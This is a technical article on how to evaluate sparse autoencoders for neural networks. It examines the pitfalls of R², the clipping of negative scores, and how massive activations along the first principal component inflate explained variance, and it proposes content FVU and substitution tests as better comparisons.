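Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, tried to describe several networks with one shared set of latents. Their main experiment used the image model DINO and the separate image and text encoders of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Each network had its own encoder and decoder, but all of them used the same 8,192 latents. The researchers compared three methods:

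- Global TopK chooses one set of 64 active latents for all the networks.
- Local TopK lets each network choose its own 64.
- USAE, an earlier method, trains with a randomly chosen network's encoder at each step.

They then measured how well latent values from each network could reconstruct the activations of each of the others, using the pooled formula and the evaluation mean. These are the scores for reconstructing DINO:

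| Source of the latent values | Global TopK | Local TopK | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image encoder | 0.559 | −0.391 | 0.017 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.407 | −4.485 | −0.005 |
| DINO itself | 0.690 | 0.069 | 0.111 |
| Mean | 0.552 | −1.602 | 0.041 |
| Mean after clipping | 0.552 | 0.023 | 0.043 |

Clipping reduces USAE's lead over Local TopK from about 1.64 to about 0.02, so a reader of the clipped scores would conclude that the two methods are equally poor.

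That conclusion has some merit, since neither method explains much of DINO's variance, but the two methods fail in different ways. USAE's scores are close to what it would get by returning DINO's mean every time. For Local TopK to score −4.485, its copies must be far too spread out, far from the right mean, or both. (If ρ is not negative, s² and ‖b‖²/V must add up to at least 4.485.) This difference is useful to someone trying to repair Local TopK, because rescaling its output might help. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues do not try to separate the possible explanations for the poor DINO scores, but they report the negative values and explain what they mean.

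### How clipping can reverse a ranking

In the DINO comparison, clipping narrows the gap but leaves the order alone. It can also change the winner, as with these two imaginary models, each with an SAE on four layers:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Mean | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −1.50 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

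B has the higher ordinary mean, but A has the higher mean after clipping. A's ordinary mean would be higher than B's only if its fourth layer scored above −0.15, but its clipped mean is higher whatever that layer scores.

Setting negative scores to zero before averaging can raise the mean but never lower it. The increase equals the total size of the negative scores divided by the number of scores, so the SAE with the largest failures gains the most. In the example, A gains 0.375 and B gains nothing.

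Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues got negative scores when they repeated the experiment with three image models, DINO, Swin and ViT, which gave nine scores for each method. Global TopK scored between 0.533 and 0.716 when reconstructing DINO or ViT, but between −1.574 and −1.854 when reconstructing Swin. Local TopK did moderately well on DINO and ViT, but scored between −9.542 and −13.691 on Swin. All nine USAE scores were positive, but the best was only 0.259.

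Without clipping, the mean R-squared scores are 0.129 for USAE, −0.156 for Global TopK and −3.522 for Local TopK. Clipping moves USAE from first to last, because its mean stays at 0.129 while the means for Global TopK and Local TopK rise to 0.406 and 0.300.

Neither order summarizes the nine scores well, because Global TopK is much better than USAE on two of the image models and much worse on the third. The low scores on Swin also depend on which networks are trained together. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added the image encoders of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, Global TopK's scores on Swin rose to between 0.476 and 0.580. With all ten networks in their study, Local TopK's worst score on Swin was −222, and Global TopK had no negative scores.

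### Clipping tokens, layers or the final average

The effect of clipping also depends on when it happens. In the four-token example from the previous section, the tokens' separate scores are 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and −0.5, and their mean is 0.475. Clipping each score at zero before averaging raises the mean to 0.60, while clipping afterward changes nothing because the mean is already positive.

The difference is much larger if the fourth token is very close to the mean and has a score of −149:

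| Score of the fourth token | No clipping | Clip each token, then average | Average, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.475 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| −149 | −36.65 | 0.60 | 0 |

The same errors can therefore give an R² of −36.65, 0.60 or 0. Clipping earlier either raises the result or leaves it unchanged. Papers that compute R² for each sample and then average, as *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* does, would need to state whether they clip the scores before averaging them. With the pooled formula, limiting each token's error to its distance from the mean would only raise R² from 0.934 to 0.937 here.

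Clipping token scores can also make two SAEs look more alike. The second SAE in that example has no negative token scores and a per-token R² of 0.710. It leads the first by 0.235 without clipping and by 0.110 with it. Readers can't recover the original gap from the published averages, while in a table of clipped layer scores they could at least see the zeros and might suspect clipping.

Clipping each layer's negative score to 0 before averaging hides failures in whole layers and favours SAEs whose scores vary widely across layers. For example, scores of 0.2 and −0.2 on two layers average to 0, the same score as returning the mean activation every time. After clipping, they average to 0.1, so the SAE appears to explain some of the variance even though, on average, it does no better than returning the mean activation.

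Clipping after averaging cannot raise a positive mean, but it can create ties. In the experiment with three image models, Global TopK and Local TopK would both get 0, although their means were −0.156 and −3.522.

### The case for clipping

R² has a maximum of 1 and no minimum, so one bad layer can outweigh any number of good ones. An SAE that reconstructed 99 layers perfectly and scored −100 on the last would have a mean of −0.01. That figure would mislead anyone choosing an SAE for the other 99 layers. Clipping negative scores to 0 would raise the mean to 0.99, which describes most of the layers much better.

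Another argument for clipping is that a researcher could use the mean instead of the SAE on any layer where the SAE performs worse than the mean. The score for that layer would then be 0, the same as its clipped score.

This is right only if the fallback mean is also the mean in the formula's denominator. In practice the fallback would be the training mean, because a researcher has to choose it before seeing the evaluation data. Delisle and Tan use the training mean in their denominator, so the fallback does score 0 with their formula. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use the evaluation mean, so with their formula the fallback scores below 0 whenever the two means differ. In the earlier example with a training mean of (2, 2) and an evaluation mean of (3, 4), it would score −5/14, or about −0.36.

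*A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) describes the same problem in leave-one-out cross-validation, where researchers test a model on one data point at a time and train it on all the others. With n points, always predicting the training mean gives a negative R² of 1 − (n/(n − 1))², or about −0.23 for ten points. For an SAE, the difference between the training and evaluation means matters mainly when the evaluation text differs from the training text, which is also when negative scores are more likely.

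A fallback for individual tokens is harder to defend. If the SAE is reconstructing the same activation it received as input, the code can compare the SAE's error with the error from predicting the mean and use whichever prediction is better. When the code uses CLIP's latent values to predict DINO's activations, it can make this comparison only if it already has the DINO activations. In either case, tokens that fall back to the mean have no active latents, so the researcher would also have to recalculate L0.

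The larger problem is that people who clip scores seldom run the fallback. They still use the SAE to read latents and perhaps put its reconstructions into the model, and an SAE that scores −4 is much worse for those purposes than one that scores 0. A clipped score can also understate how well an SAE could do. McCann's SAE would have scored 0 on the layers where it failed, although a rotation raised its score to at least 0.85. Clipping can also hide a mistake in the code, because a researcher who sees −42 would look for one, but might take a 0 to mean that the SAE is weak.

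Clipping negative scores to zero is therefore reasonable when the researcher actually replaces the reconstruction with the mean, uses separate data to decide where to do so, and scores the result. That score needs a label such as "R² with mean fallback". Clipping scores just to tidy a table removes the results that most need an explanation.

McCann and Ognev and colleagues, like Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, print their negative scores without clipping. *Higher order statistics of shear field* (2020), a cosmology paper, prints a dash in place of any negative R² and leaves out the other error measures for those cases. A dash is better than a zero because nobody will average it by accident, but it still hides the difference between −0.01 and −200.

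### Other ways to report negative scores

The simplest alternative is to print every score. A table with one row per layer takes little space, and readers can then calculate any average they like. Most papers also need a summary, and the choice of summary can matter as much as clipping does. These are four possibilities for the nine scores of each method in the experiment with three image models:

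| Summary | Global TopK | Local TopK | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.562 | 0.335 | 0.137 |
| Number of negative scores | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lowest R² | −1.854 | −13.691 | 0.040 |
| Geometric mean of the FVU (lower is better) | 0.74 | 1.52 | 0.87 |

The median is hardly affected by one terrible layer, and it does not replace negative scores with zero. But the four lowest of the nine scores could all fall to −200 without changing it. The median ranks the three methods in the same order as the clipped mean.

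Reporting the number of negative scores makes up for some of this. "Median 0.562, with three of nine scores below zero" is a fair short description of Global TopK. But the count doesn't show how far below zero the scores are. In the main experiment, USAE's −0.005 and Local TopK's −4.485 would count the same. Reporting the lowest score as well solves that problem.

Plotting the FVU on a logarithmic axis works well. The FVU is never negative, so every score fits except a perfect 0, and a horizontal line at 1 marks the score for predicting the mean. Local TopK's best and worst results with the three image models have FVUs of 0.331 and 14.691, and both would be easy to read. On an ordinary R² axis extending to −13.691, the good scores would be squeezed together at the top. An R² axis that started at 0 would hide the negative scores, much as clipping does.

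Averaging on the logarithmic axis gives the geometric mean of the FVU. It ranks Global TopK first, USAE second and Local TopK last, a different order from either the ordinary mean or the clipped mean. It seems the most sensible of the three here, because it reflects Global TopK's good results and still counts Local TopK's very large errors. But nearly perfect scores influence it heavily. Two layers with FVUs of 0.001 and 10 have a geometric mean of 0.1, which looks good even though the SAE fails on one of them.

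If a few unusual tokens cause the negative score, excluding them by a published rule is better than clipping, which most helps whichever SAE has the worst errors. Cagnetta and Acevedo exclude tokens based on the length of their activations. This rule depends only on the activations, so it removes the same tokens for every SAE. It changed their scores by less than 0.03 for every model except Qwen3-8B.

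The sign of the score can also be useful. *On the Shape of Brainscores for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes a procedure that adds features to a linear regression and stops when the average R² on test data becomes negative, which the paper treats as a typical sign of overfitting. If the code had clipped the scores at zero first, the procedure would never have stopped early. Similarly, an automatic SAE check that flags R² below zero has to run before any clipping.

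## Comparing layers and models whose variance differs

The denominator of R² is the variance of the activations, which differs between layers and models, so two SAEs can have the same score with very different errors. The variance can differ enormously in language models, because a few very large values often account for almost all of it in the middle layers and much less of it in the first and last.

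### Why it usually helps to divide by each layer's variance

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on all the layers of a model at once. Activations grow from layer to layer, so minimising the raw squared error would have favoured the layers with the largest activations. They instead minimised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the error at each layer by that layer's variance.

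Lawson and colleagues' results also support using the FVU to compare models. They tested Pythia models, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. The mean squared error was about four times as high for Pythia-1B (0.455) as for Pythia-410M (0.113), but the FVUs were much closer, at 0.095 and 0.081. Replacing the models' activations with the reconstructions raised the prediction loss by similar amounts, 0.404 for Pythia-1B and 0.414 for Pythia-410M, so the mean squared error would have been a poor guide to how much the reconstructions harmed prediction.

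Dividing error by variance makes sense because most current transformers rescale each token's vector before a layer processes it, so an error of a given size matters less on a long vector than on a short one. But this argument supports scaling each error by the length of its own vector, while pooled R² uses one denominator for all tokens. If a few very long vectors supply most of the variance, the errors on every other token are divided by a number that has little to do with those tokens.

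### Massive activations and the first principal component

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described the values responsible in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a coordinate of a token's vector a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and around 1,000 or more times the median at that layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 coordinates per layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest magnitude is about 2,600, and the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

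These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. But when Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages instead left accuracy at 68.94%.

A value can be the same wherever it occurs and still create a lot of variance, because most tokens don't have it. Suppose that one token in 128 lies 100 units away from the others in a fixed direction, and that the others have a total variance of 1. The unusual tokens add (1/128) × (127/128) × 100², or about 77.5, to the average squared distance from the mean. About 98.7% of the variance then lies along that direction, which is the layer's first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most.

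Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a similar result for activations whose mean has not been subtracted. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the summed squared length of all the others, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. They also showed that the large values cause the concentration. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others instead of becoming about 100 times as long, and the variety of directions in the middle layers no longer collapsed.

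PC1's share of the variance changes with depth because the massive activations are present in only some layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to a few early MLPs. They persist through the middle layers because the residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find them from roughly 20% to 85% of the way through a model, after which the lengths of the tokens' activation vectors become more equal again.

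### Splitting the FVU along PC1

Let v₁ be a vector of length 1 along PC1, and let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. The error has one part along v₁ and another part, e⊥, perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up:

‖e‖² = (v₁·e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

The same is true of x − μ, an activation's displacement from the mean. That gives three ratios, with each sum running over all tokens:

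- w₁ = Σ(v₁·(x − μ))² / Σ‖x − μ‖², PC1's share of the variance
- FVU_PC1 = Σ(v₁·e)² / Σ(v₁·(x − μ))², the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the SAE misses
- FVU_content = Σ‖e⊥‖² / Σ‖(x − μ)⊥‖², the fraction of the remaining variance that it misses

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". Adding the two parts of the error and dividing by the total variance gives

FVU_total = w₁·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁)·FVU_content

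If the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly, the first term is zero and

FVU_content / FVU_total = 1 / (1 − w₁)

This ratio is the factor by which the usual score understates the content error. Here are two imaginary layers, with PC1 reconstructed perfectly in both:

| | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Content FVU | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total FVU | 0.003 | 0.18 |
| R² | 0.997 | 0.82 |
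| Understatement factor | 100 | 1.11 |

The middle layer's SAE misses 30% of the content variance and the final layer's SAE misses 20%, but their R² values make the middle layer's SAE look far better.

The factor 1/(1 − w₁) is accurate only if PC1 contributes very little to the total error. In the middle layer, an FVU_PC1 of 0.003 would nearly double the total FVU, to about 0.006, so the ratio of content FVU to total FVU would be about 50 instead of 100.

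### Measurements on language models

Delisle and Tan studied ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They collected residual stream activations after the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of up to 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 and four times as many latents as activation dimensions. Each training run lasted 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations.

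They report total and content FVU on 200,000 test tokens for every model except Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three or five training runs:

| Model | w₁ | R² | Content FVU | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.330 | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.991 | 0.227 | 26.4 |
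| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.990 | 0.149 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.284 | 22.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.980 | 0.113 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest R² and the worst content FVU. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest R², although its content FVU is better than that of four other models. In all nine models, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error, and the measured ratio was within 0.2% of the predicted value, 1/(1 − w₁).

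The content FVU removes one distortion from the comparison but leaves others, so it doesn't show which model has the best SAE either. Every SAE had 64 active latents per token, but the activations had between 512 and 4,096 dimensions, and larger models may need more latents.

The model depends on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value in Qwen-2.5-7B with the average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. An SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 would be useless as a replacement for the activations, and its R² would correctly be low. But all of these SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so it raises every score without helping to tell a good SAE from a poor one.

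### Layers within one model

Delisle and Tan also measured PC1's share at every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column of this table gives the R² of an imaginary SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and has a content FVU of 0.2 at every layer:

| Layer | w₁ | R² if content FVU is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 0.820 |
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.842 |
| 2 | 59.4% | 0.919 |
| 4 | 93.3% | 0.987 |
| 8 | 87.3% | 0.975 |
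| 9 | 78.1% | 0.956 |
| 10 | 45.4% | 0.891 |
| 11 | 64.0% | 0.928 |

The content error is the same at every layer, but a plot of these scores would make SAEs seem to work best in the middle of the model. The pattern comes from training, since PC1 accounted for between 3.7% and 5.0% of the variance at every layer in randomly initialised copies of the model.

In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for 93.8% of the variance at layer 3, 93.0% at layer 12 and 11.1% at layer 23, the last layer. If PC1 is reconstructed perfectly, the understatement factors are about 16, 14 and 1.1. SAEs with the same content FVU at all three layers would therefore have a total FVU more than ten times larger at layer 23 than at the other two. Removing PC1 also made the most important latents much more consistent between training runs at layers 3 and 12, where it dominates the variance, but not at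 layer 23.

### The first token and the length of the passages

Leaving out the first token, where massive activations often occur, is enough for some models but not others. Delisle and Tan found that it reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B the share only fell from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed above 99%.

The software's settings also affect the result. By default, the software adds a start-of-text marker as the first token of Llama's input. Without the marker, leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the first token reduced the share from 77% to 67%, and leaving out all special tokens reduced it to 15%.

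The length of the passages also changes w₁, because longer passages contain fewer first tokens in proportion. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published SAE for Pythia-160M at three lengths, counting all tokens:

| Passage length | w₁ | R² | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 0.976 | 0.194 |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 0.937 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 0.881 | 0.178 |

With longer passages, R² fell by almost 0.1 while the content error fell slightly. Two models evaluated on passages of different lengths could differ this much in R² without any difference between their SAEs.

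### Published SAEs

The effect is much smaller in several widely used releases. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for six of them:

| Release | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

A ratio near 1 means the ordinary R² describes the content about as well as it describes the whole. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start-of-text and end-of-text tokens, which removes many of the massive activations. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token's activation before encoding it. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio was 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on the originals.

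Even in Gemma Scope, the ratio varies by layer. These are three SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, each with 128k latents:

| Layer | L0 | R² | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 88.8 | 0.853 | 0.152 |
| 21 | 110.0 | 0.854 | 0.227 |
| 35 | 95.2 | 0.813 | 0.197 |

The SAEs on layers 9 and 21 have almost the same R², but the one on layer 21 leaves about 50% more content variance unexplained, even though it has more active latents. The layer 35 SAE is the worst of the three by R², but the layer 21 SAE is the worst by content FVU.

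Comparisons within a layer are much safer. Delisle and Tan tested four Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 21. The SAEs' total FVUs ranged from 0.146 to 0.249, but the ratio was 1.555 for all four, so ranking them by R² gives the same order as ranking them by content FVU.

Two sets of SAEs for the same model can also have very different R² values because different tokens were included in the calculation. One Llama Scope SAE for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B has an R² of 0.682, while the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on that layer have an R² of 0.992. Their content FVUs are much closer, at 0.325 and 0.255. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from L0, which was about 35 for the Llama Scope SAE and 64 for Delisle and Tan's.

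Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3 models, shows what can happen when an evaluation includes tokens that the training left out. Its developers removed activations with extreme lengths before training but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried several. The table compares all tokens with those no longer than ten times the median, for SAEs with k = 50 on Qwen3-8B:

| Layer | Tokens | w₁ | R² | Content FVU |
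|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 99.7% | −0.021 | 178 |
| 7 | Filtered | 2.9% | 0.760 | 0.247 |
| 18 | All | 99.1% | 0.775 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Filtered | 2.5% | 0.671 | 0.337 |
| 30 | All | 75.0% | 0.926 | 0.295 |
| 30 | Filtered | 8.0% | 0.717 | 0.308 |

Filtering out only about 0.8% of the tokens moved layer 7 from the worst R² of the three layers to the best. At layer 18, R² on all tokens was 0.775 even though the content error was more than 20 times the content variance. Clipping would not have revealed this problem, because the R² was positive. At layer 7, the shortcut 1/(1 − w₁) gives a ratio of roughly 345 instead of the measured 175 because the SAE reconstructs PC1 poorly, so it is better to compute the content FVU directly.

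The right cutoff also depends on the layer. A cutoff of 20 times the median removed the same tokens as stricter cutoffs at layers 7 and 18, but removed none at layer 30.

An SAE trained on filtered data can reconstruct activations poorly if it later has to handle the tokens that were removed. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs on filtered activations and then used them on all tokens. R² was −2.53, and GPT-2's prediction loss with the reconstructions in place was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for ordinary SAEs. On tokens below the cutoff, the filtered SAEs did slightly better than the ordinary ones, with a content FVU of 0.134 against 0.136. A filtered SAE is therefore suitable for those tokens, as long as the model keeps its original activations for the rest.

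### Training the SAE without PC1

Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 before the activations reach the SAE, a method they call bypass. They compute the mean and PC1 from the training activations, subtract both from each activation, and train the SAE on what is left. Before a reconstruction goes back into the model, they add back the mean and the token's original PC1 value. The model still gets the signal it depends on without the SAE having to encode it.

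This reduced the content FVU in all nine models. It fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, and by between 0.8% and 4.9% in the other eight. Replacing Qwen's activations with the reconstructions also raised its prediction loss by 44% less than before, compared with 0.6% to 10.6% less for the other models.

In Qwen, R² rose only from 0.99963 to 0.99976 as the SAE's content error fell by a third. R² is also a strange measure for an SAE trained this way, since nearly all of the variance is in the PC1 value, which never passed through the latents.

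Removing PC1 from the input probably produces this gain by freeing latents that the SAE would otherwise use to represent it. On tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the average was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

Much of Qwen's improvement was nevertheless on unusual tokens. The 1.9% of tokens with the longest vectors accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction in content error. On the other 98%, content error fell by about 15%. In GPT-2, by contrast, ordinary tokens accounted for 84% of the reduction. A few tokens can therefore still strongly affect the content FVU, so it's useful to compute it with and without them.

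Bypass also stores one extra number per token, the PC1 value. To make the comparison fair, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 63 latents plus that number. These kept 99.4% of the large gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% of the small gains in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, so the extra number accounts for almost none of the gain in Qwen and some of the gain in the other three models.

### A research log on Pythia models

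*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, reports a case in which R² and the model's behaviour moved in opposite directions. Its main experiment compares TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths and six values of k. These are the results for the middle layer at k = 8:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
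| Squared distance from the mean per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Increase in prediction loss with reconstructions | 66% | 76.5% |

The error is 3.7 times larger in Pythia-410M, but the variance is 18 times larger, so R² is higher. At all six values of k in the middle layer, the larger model likewise had the higher R² and the greater proportional increase in loss. The difference in loss was largest at k = 8.

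The log also includes the participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions and equals 1 when all of it lies along a single direction. The ratio was 1.18 for the middle layer of Pythia-410M and 3.96 for that of Pythia-70M. These values imply that PC1 had about 92% of the variance in the larger model and between 26% and 50% in the smaller one. If the SAEs reconstructed PC1 perfectly, the content FVU was between 0.48 and 0.50 for Pythia-410M and between 0.26 and 0.39 for Pythia-70M. The SAE for the larger model would then have reconstructed the content less accurately, despite its higher R². But this depends on the assumption about PC1. If the SAE for Pythia-410M missed just 1% of the variance along PC1, its content FVU would be about 0.37, which is within the range for the smaller model.

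Cosine similarity, another measure of reconstruction, only partly agreed with the increase in loss. In a second run that added Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity at k = 8 was 0.856 for Pythia-70M, 0.869 for Pythia-160M and 0.809 for Pythia-410M. Both measures were worst for the largest model, but cosine similarity was best for Pythia-160M, whose loss increased more than that of Pythia-70M.

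This small study trained one SAE per setting, on only 10 million tokens, and evaluated each on about 51,000. The confidence intervals for the two losses at k = 8 overlap. In the second run, only 15% of the latents for Pythia-70M and 12% of those for Pythia-410M ever fired at k = 8. The SAEs for the larger model have more latents, so the same amount of training probably left them less fully trained.

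Longer training supported this at k = 32. With 10 million tokens, the reconstructions raised the loss by 26.9% for Pythia-70M and 28.6% for Pythia-410M. With 100 million, the increases were 10.2% and 8.0%, so the larger model had the smaller increase. At k = 8, the log includes longer training only for Pythia-70M. Five times as many tokens cut the increase in loss from 66% to 33%, while R² rose only from 0.807 to 0.863. The log is therefore weak evidence that SAEs work less well on larger models. Its measurements of error and variance are still a clear example of how R² can rise when the absolute error has also risen.

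### SAEs trained on what an earlier layer can't predict

Much of a layer's variance was already present in earlier layers, since the residual stream carries it forward. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) remove this part before training. They choose a few layers and fit a linear map, with an offset, that predicts each chosen layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer. The SAE for the later layer learns only the remainder. To reconstruct the full activation, they apply the same map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output. They call the result a residualized SAE, or ReSAE.

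On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with k between 40 and 320, ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the variance in the original activations, while ReSAEs explained 78.0% to 86.4%. The ReSAEs scored lower still on the remainder they had trained on, explaining 69.6% to 83.2% of its variance. Both ReSAE scores are legitimate, but they have different denominators, and only the score on the original activations is comparable with an ordinary SAE's.

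Despite their lower R², the ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better in many of the tests. Poduval and colleagues replaced all four layers at once. When every SAE received activations from the unmodified model, the ReSAEs gave a lower prediction loss at every k. At k = 320 the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

Replacing the layers in sequence is harder, because each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already changed. In this setting, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest values of k, and ReSAEs did better at k = 160 and 320. On Gemma-2-9B with k = 160, the loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with ReSAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs, depending on how far apart the layers were.

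Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs preserve more of the information the model uses, while explained variance also counts information that the model merely passes along. That is plausible, but ReSAEs have another advantage at later layers. A ReSAE's reconstruction of the fourth layer draws on the latents of all four layers, whereas an ordinary SAE uses only its own k latents. Some of the improvement in loss could come from that extra information. ReSAEs also usually scored lower than ordinary SAEs in a test of removing a misleading attribute from a classifier on Pythia.

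### Image models

Massive activations also occur in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance in patch activations. Their BatchTopK SAEs, with an average L0 of 32, had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343.

The very long vectors in these models tend to belong to background patches, which the model reuses for its own calculations. Adding tokens called registers gives it somewhere else to put the results. Some versions of DINOv2 have registers from the start of training. It is also possible to add one afterwards and redirect the output of certain neurons to it. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on both kinds:

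| Version of DINOv2-base | w₁ | R² | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.987 | 0.343 |
| Register added later, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 0.915 | 0.349 |
| Register added later, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 0.585 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.572 | 0.441 |

The SAEs became worse at reconstructing content when registers removed the large values, but by much less than the fall in R² from 0.987 to below 0.6 suggests. Training without PC1 reduced the content FVU only slightly on the standard version, to 0.333. The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images.

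Gohil, Sheng and Feng made a much larger comparison in *ViSAEBench*, training 60 SAEs on five vision transformers of the same size, using the same images. They scored each SAE on seven measures and calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of image model and how much from the SAE's settings. The image model accounted for more than 60% of the variation on five measures and more than 90% on three. Reconstruction error was the only measure for which the SAE's settings mattered most.

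Changes to an SAE therefore show up most clearly in reconstruction error, which makes it useful for tuning an SAE on one model. Gohil and colleagues argue that it can't be used alone to compare SAEs across models. They report that it diverged from how well the reconstructions preserved performance on other tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.70. This supports their argument only if higher means better for both measures. If higher means worse for reconstruction, a negative correlation is expected, because larger errors should do more damage. The correlation is also weak evidence by itself if it is between five averages, one for each image model, because five items in random order would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 23% of the time.

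### What to report in a comparison

For a comparison between layers or models, a table should have one row for each SAE and include these columns:

- pooled R² and L0
- w₁, measured on the same tokens as R²
- content FVU, with PC1 taken from the training activations
- squared error and squared distance from the mean, both per token
- the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations

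The evaluation should use the same text, passage length and rules for excluding tokens throughout.

All of this takes little more computation than R² alone. Once PC1 is known, the code needs only two extra running totals, the squared error and the squared distance from the mean, both measured along PC1. Subtracting each from its ordinary total and dividing the remaining error by the remaining variance gives the content FVU.

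Removing one direction may not be enough. If PC2, the direction with the next most variance, dominates the remaining variance, the content FVU has the same weakness as R². This is not a serious problem in Pythia-160M, where PC2 has at most about 15% of the remaining variance at any layer. In a layer without massive activations, PC1 may be an ordinary direction that carries information about the text. In that case, R² is the more natural score.

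When a paper reports R² without a content FVU, readers can still calculate an upper limit on the content FVU. They first measure w₁, PC1's share of the variance, using the same kind of text and the same exclusions as the paper. This doesn't require the SAE, because w₁ depends only on the model's activations. The content FVU is at most (1 − R²)/(1 − w₁). With an R² of 0.99, the SAE misses at most 2% of the content variance if w₁ is 0.5, but could miss up to 50% if w₁ is 0.98.

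## Checking whether the model still works on the reconstruction

Researchers can calculate R² from the activations and their reconstructions, without running the rest of the model. To find out whether the model still works, they replace the activations with the reconstructions and measure how much its predictions change. The two checks can disagree because R² treats errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, while errors in some directions may change the model's predictions a lot and errors in others hardly at all.

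### The substitution test

The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on held-out text and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text, stopping at the SAE's layer.
3. Encode and decode each token's activation, undo any normalisation, and put the result in place of the original.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the new probabilities.
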